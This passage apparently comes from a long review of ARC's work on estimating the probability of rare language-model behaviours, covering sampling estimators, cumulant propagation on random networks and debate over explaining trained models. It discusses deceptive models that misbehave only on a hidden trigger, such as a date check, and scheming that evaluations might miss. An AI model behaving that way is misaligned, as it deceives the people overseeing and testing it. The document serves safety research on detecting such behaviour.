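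Matolcsi considers the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He adds that these first experiments were far from conclusive, but that the paper shouldn't count as evidence for the ideas.

The benchmark couldn't test the case that matters most to ARC, where it is infeasible to find an input that produces the target output. Every target token had appeared in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion samples, so finding such an input was always feasible. Importance sampling should fail when it isn't, as in the SHA-256 example. Wu and Hilton give this as one reason to keep working on activation extrapolation, and call QLD an early proof of concept. Their other reason is that activation extrapolation, unlike importance sampling, could lead to a new training method. QLD is also a weak test of ARC's theory, because it assumes independence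 only once, at the end of the network, and ignores how the earlier layers work.

On the other hand, the comparison may overstate how well QLD does against importance sampling. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced samplers such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but the researchers didn't implement them because they were more excited about activation extrapolation.

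Wu and Hilton acknowledge two main limitations. Real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The dangerous behaviours they have in mind involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world. But they point out that a formal definition can cover more than it seems. For example, "M writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES".

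### Scoring the raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models, distributions and measured probabilities. They object that Wu and Hilton's adjustment relies on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. They score the raw estimates instead, with

loss = p^(α−2) ∫ (u − p)(u + ε)^(−α) du, integrated from p to p̂.

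The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. If ε is zero, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting α to 1.5 gives a symmetric loss, which is 2.96 for a tenfold error in either direction.

They also introduce a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from near the end of the network and ranks them by how close t comes to having the highest logit. It sets a cutoff that keeps the top 40%, copies those vectors to restore the population, and moves them at random without letting any fall below the cutoff. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats until t has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so a probability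 of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. The random moves follow a distribution based on real activations but with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Like QLD, GA-AMLS doesn't need an input that produces t, but it may reach activations that no input could produce.

With α = 1.5, the average losses on the four-layer model were 28 for GA-AMLS, 47 for QLD, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. GA-AMLS also had clearly the lowest loss on the one-layer model and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD had the lowest loss at all three sizes. Its loss on the four-layer model was 857, compared with 4,547 for GA-AMLS and hundreds of thousands for MHIS and ITGIS.

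MHIS and ITGIS fell from first to last because of the scoring. Both methods often found no input that produced t and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment turns each zero into a small positive number, while Parulekar and Liu score the zeros unadjusted. With their settings for α = 2, an estimate of zero receives a loss of about 300,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁷. Parulekar and Liu also compare QLD with GA-AMLS on the Itakura–Saito loss and on squared error in the logarithm, apparently again without adjustment, and which method does better similarly depends on the measure.

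Parulekar and Liu are right that a tester wouldn't know the true probabilities, but their ranking of the importance samplers mostly reflects how heavily they penalize an estimate of zero. One compromise would be to fit the adjustment on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure. Both papers already use such tokens to tune their methods.

QLD does well with α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. This setting penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, so high guesses score better even if they are less accurate. Wrongly assuming independence usually made the estimates too high here, but it made the estimate far too low in Xu's example of 20 features, so a tester can't rely on the error being in a particular direction.

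GA-AMLS makes a similar assumption, since its distribution treats the rescaled activations as independent. In a test on hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, its estimate was at least a thousand times too low for 8% of target tokens. This rose to 92% with a Gaussian in place of the heavier-tailed distribution, and fell to zero when the activations shared a tail, so that extreme values tended to occur together. The test covered only 12 tokens per distribution, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed shape of a tail that few samples reach.

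GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance samplers. The "true" probabilities are noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently on the symmetric loss, though it still did better on the rarer remaining tokens. They also fixed a bug in QLD's code and report that this improved its results, so the 2024 scores probably understate QLD somewhat.

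### Sampling on larger models

Researchers working with larger models usually estimate how often a model's answer to one fixed prompt will be harmful. The randomness in that case comes from sampling the answer, whereas in ARC's problem it comes from the input.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. But when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

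Importance sampling can estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples by drawing answers from an unsafe version of the same model. This version is made by adding the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples while it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. The answers are then reweighted by how likely the original model was to give them. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The brute-force checks used 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm estimates much smaller than 10⁻⁴.

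These probabilities can change greatly with the wording of the request. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but an ordinary paraphrase raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for similar prompts, and even weaker evidence that it is low for an unknown trigger.

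In a 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model. They extend this line to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

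The experiment tested whether the method could distinguish requests that the original model accepted at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never accepted. The method did this as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts. This result shows how well the method ranks requests, not whether its probabilities are correct. Like activation extrapolation, the method can give a positive estimate even if the original model never gives a harmful answer. But it needs a second model that misbehaves often, and the straight line it relies on is only an observed pattern.

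Other methods steer the sampling towards rare outputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story off and let the model write a new ending, favouring changes that made the text harder to read, and then corrected for this bias. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could with about as many generated tokens.

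In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They regularly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers whose internal representations suggest that the event is more likely. Ideally, these shifts would be guided by the exact probability that each unfinished answer leads to the event. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this is the same probability one is trying to estimate.

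In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) come closer to ARC's question because they vary the prompt. For each prompt in a small test set, they measure the probability of a harmful output, often by calculating the chance of one specific harmful answer. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to that of the worst prompt in a much larger set. They assume that, for the worst prompt's probability p, −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

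The experiments tested forecasts for prompt sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, with both sets drawn from the same distribution. The method works if the worst prompts continue a pattern already visible among less bad ones. A model that misbehaves only when it detects a specific signal, like Hilton's model that checks whether 2032 has arrived, might show no such pattern, since it could behave equally well on every prompt without the signal.

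## Proofs and measurements on untrained networks

On small language models, the method inspired by ARC's ideas performed worse than importance sampling. ARC also had no clear standard for when an estimator was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the standard, explained in its *Competing with sampling*, that an estimator that works from a network's internals should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

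ARC started with networks whose weights are random. Training puts structure into a network, and an estimator that misses this structure can be badly wrong. For example, it might multiply the rates of features as if they were independent when they share a hidden cause. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator can work from the weights alone. If ARC's approach failed on these networks, it would be unlikely to work on trained ones.

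ARC's researchers first practised on a geometric problem, estimating what fraction of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every one of k random directions. The fraction is 2⁻ᵏ on average, but it depends on which k directions are drawn. Their algorithm adds these directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region that remains. They extended it to estimate how often a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula.

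### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic estimator can always meet the new standard, given a suitable explanation of the network. Let M be the network, with any catastrophe detector attached, and θ its parameters. The estimator receives θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. It must run in time of order Time(M)/ε², which is the time needed to run M on 1/ε² random inputs. Its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of M's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging those runs. The length of π must be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.

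Stated like this, the principle is trivially true, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks the estimator for the average over x when c is random. The accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

A short explanation can't list the answer for every context, so it has to contain information about the network that helps with most contexts.

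The principle isn't fully formal, because ARC has no definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate follows from the network's structure, whereas sampling assumes that unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that M's average output over n-bit inputs is 0, but M returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs we check. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator without further information gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred known outputs and still uses an average of 0 for the other inputs. If M always returns 1, this estimate is far too low. ARC responds that M would then behave this way for a reason, which π should supply.

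An example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* shows how a guess made without sampling can be more accurate than sampling. Each number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Estimating the average score from a million random numbers gives an error of about 10⁻³. If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the true average should be only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ from zero, so guessing zero without checking any numbers is about 30 times as accurate as taking a million samples.

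How much the explanation must contain depends on why the default estimate is wrong. Suppose M is a circuit that turns 100 bits into a 0 or a 1, and that treating its parts as independent gives an average output of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, π should describe the resulting correlations. But if the circuit ignores all but its first 10 bits and happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings, π only has to identify the bits that matter, and the estimator can check the settings itself. If it has time to check only half of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle only requires the estimator to match sampling. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

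An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so in a "train and explain" version of the conjecture, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, with access to the same random choices and a similar amount of computing time. For example, training might try a huge number of random settings and keep the one with the strangest average output. The finished weights might offer no short explanation of that output, but the explaining algorithm would have access to the selection process. It could only assert in π that the selection had happened, and the estimator would have to rely on that assertion without verifying it. ARC accepts this limitation because an estimator that had to allow for such selection without the information in π might need to run for longer by a factor of the number of parameters.

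### Cumulant propagation

For random networks π can be empty, so researchers can test the principle without knowing how to write explanations. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton on language models.)

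Each network has L hidden layers of width n, with n inputs and n outputs. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs for one particular network, without running any inputs through it.

Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activations at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. These describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so the higher cumulants of a Gaussian are all zero. In other distributions, the higher cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian, such as skew. Writing κ for a cumulant, the average product of three variables is

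E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

Dropping the last term means assuming that the three variables are connected only in pairs. Ignoring all cumulants above some order K is thus a form of the presumption of independence. Stopping at K = 2 gives roughly the Gaussian propagation that Xu described.

The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the input and updates them at each step. As in Gaussian propagation, matrix multiplication needs no approximation. The third-order cumulants change in the same way as the covariances, but with three copies of the matrix instead of two.

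The nonlinear function requires an approximation. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables, and calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with a series that they cut short. For example, take two Gaussian neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c. After a ReLU, their covariance is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

In a wide random network, c is typically of order 1/√n for two different neurons, or about 0.06 at width 256. The second term is then about 2% of the first, so dropping it matters little. But the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so c = 1, and the first term alone gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.34. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore treat quantities that involve the same neuron more than once separately, and calculate Gaussian variances exactly.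 When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises part of the next order. Without these two adjustments, the method could no longer compete with sampling.

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. Each extra order reduces the error by a factor of about n in a wide enough network, but takes about n times as much computation. The method still models one layer at a time, so its estimate could be wrong for a network that computed the same complicated function twice. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such a network.

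### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε² as the width n grows. Sampling takes time of the same order, since it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. If ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, a version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n. At width 256, sampling would need about 65,000 runs to reach an ε² of 1/n².

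This confirms the matching sampling principle in one case, but the conditions are restrictive. The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem doesn't bound the error for weights chosen by training or by an adversary. The accuracy can improve only as fast as some fixed power of n, so the theorem doesn't cover ever-higher accuracy at a fixed width. The proof also requires polynomial activations, which excludes ReLUs, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend it to them.

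### Measurements at width 256

The experiments did use ReLUs, with K from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues compared each estimate with an average over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples, and counted the arithmetic operations each method needed for a given accuracy. The compact versions of their algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly, a standard improvement on random sampling, gained a factor of only 1 to 10.

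These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. In the current code, other steps that make up a small fraction of the arithmetic take most of the running time, though Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

Narrow networks are a more basic problem, because a higher K can make the estimates worse. The error also grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. Going from four to eight layers at K = 4 would then multiply the error by 16, while sampling error would stay the same.

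If the conjecture is right, depth matters only relative to width. A random network with 100 layers of width 10,000 would have a lower ratio of depth to width than the four-layer networks on which the method did well. But a chatbot writing a long answer goes through far more layers, and it uses the same weights for every token. *Competing with sampling* suggests that random networks that reuse weights this way would be much harder to handle, because interesting structure can arise in them by chance.

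### Rare events and training

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output became a probability. They used 205 random networks with four hidden layers. With K set to 3, the method took about as much compute as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, the relative error was under 30%. Sampling would have taken about six million runs to match that accuracy. The method also beat three other baselines for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

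This is the best evidence so far that an estimate can remain useful where sampling with the same amount of compute fails, but it doesn't show that the method would find a hidden trigger. The rare event was a large output from a random network, and the method could extrapolate to it from the ordinary behaviour of the activations. Whether a deceptive model acts could depend on an arrangement of weights that a random network would almost never contain.

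The estimates are differentiable, so Wu and colleagues could also train a network on them. They took a random "teacher" network of width 16 and trained a "student" of width 8 to imitate it, by gradient descent on the estimated average loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples with similar computation per step. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student stops being random. The networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation works worst on narrow networks. The student only had to imitate the teacher's ordinary outputs, so the experiment didn't test whether this kind of training can remove dangerous behaviour that samples would miss, which is the main reason to use it.

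### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has opened the problem of depth to a public contest. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes, in the later rounds, for improvements on its algorithms for random MLPs. In August, a contestant called skibidi toilet described an entry for networks with 32 layers of width 256 in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (2026). Doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so the entry only needs to average carefully over the input's direction. It does this by cubature, which normally means evaluating a function at well-chosen points. It therefore seems closer to an efficient form of sampling than to a mechanistic estimate. ARC had posted no later research results on its blog by mid-November 2026.

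Learned structure is a harder obstacle than depth. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of randomly generated maths problems. It is easy to measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The inputs come from a simple formula, so the only difficulty is understanding the model.

One of ARC's ideas is to treat trained weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random part that existing methods can handle. ARC has started with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. Even there, it doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work, because training could make the high-order cumulants the largest ones. Instead, it would record the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the network during training and supply them as the explanation. In late 2025, its researchers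 were still looking for an efficient way to calculate the answer from those coefficients.

AlgZoo, a collection of models ARC released in 2026, shows how much work remains. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned a simple algorithmic task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they did not fully understand a model with 432 parameters. ARC ultimately wants explanations that an algorithm can use, even if no human can read them, so failing to understand a model by hand doesn't rule out success. But ARC has no general format for such explanations yet, and it would be hard to design one without worked examples.

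Also, no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC plans to learn about the inputs from samples, which in simple cases can be more accurate than averaging the model's outputs on the same samples. Suppose x is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we want the average of x². With T samples, we could average their squares, or estimate the mean as m and calculate m² + 1. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error is about 6/T for the first method and 4/T for the second. The gain depends on knowing that x is Gaussian, and nobody has a comparable description of real prompts.

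### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Matolcsi doubts that ARC can say what an explanation of a trained model should cover. If GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American history, not in the network, so an explanation has to treat this as a brute fact about the data. But if it can also treat "the model behaves well whenever testers ask it to" as a brute fact, it will miss the kind of pattern that could hide deception.

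Looking for the deepest explanations wouldn't solve this. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its compute rediscovering gravity before it reached anything relevant to deception. One commenter suggested that the search could learn which facts to take as given the way training does. Matolcsi replied that training only has to find whatever improves the model's performance, whereas the search would also have to expose scheming even when scheming didn't help explain that performance, while ignoring countless other details that didn't help explain it either.

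In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano, replied that the plan had changed. ARC no longer treats facts about pure computation as brute facts. For example, if a chess program wins far less often after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to predict this from the program and the rules more accurately than by playing out games. ARC also no longer expects to decide which behaviours are worth explaining. It wants one explanation, about as long as the model's list of parameters, that helps answer typical questions about the model. The estimator would work out unstructured details as needed and get more of them right the longer it ran.

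ARC would accept brute facts only about the data, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts should exclude it.

The reply gives a clearer answer to where the line should fall, and ARC can test it. But it also requires ARC to explain everything a model has learned to compute, and the reply's author agreed that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. ARC hasn't yet done this for a model with 432 parameters. Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
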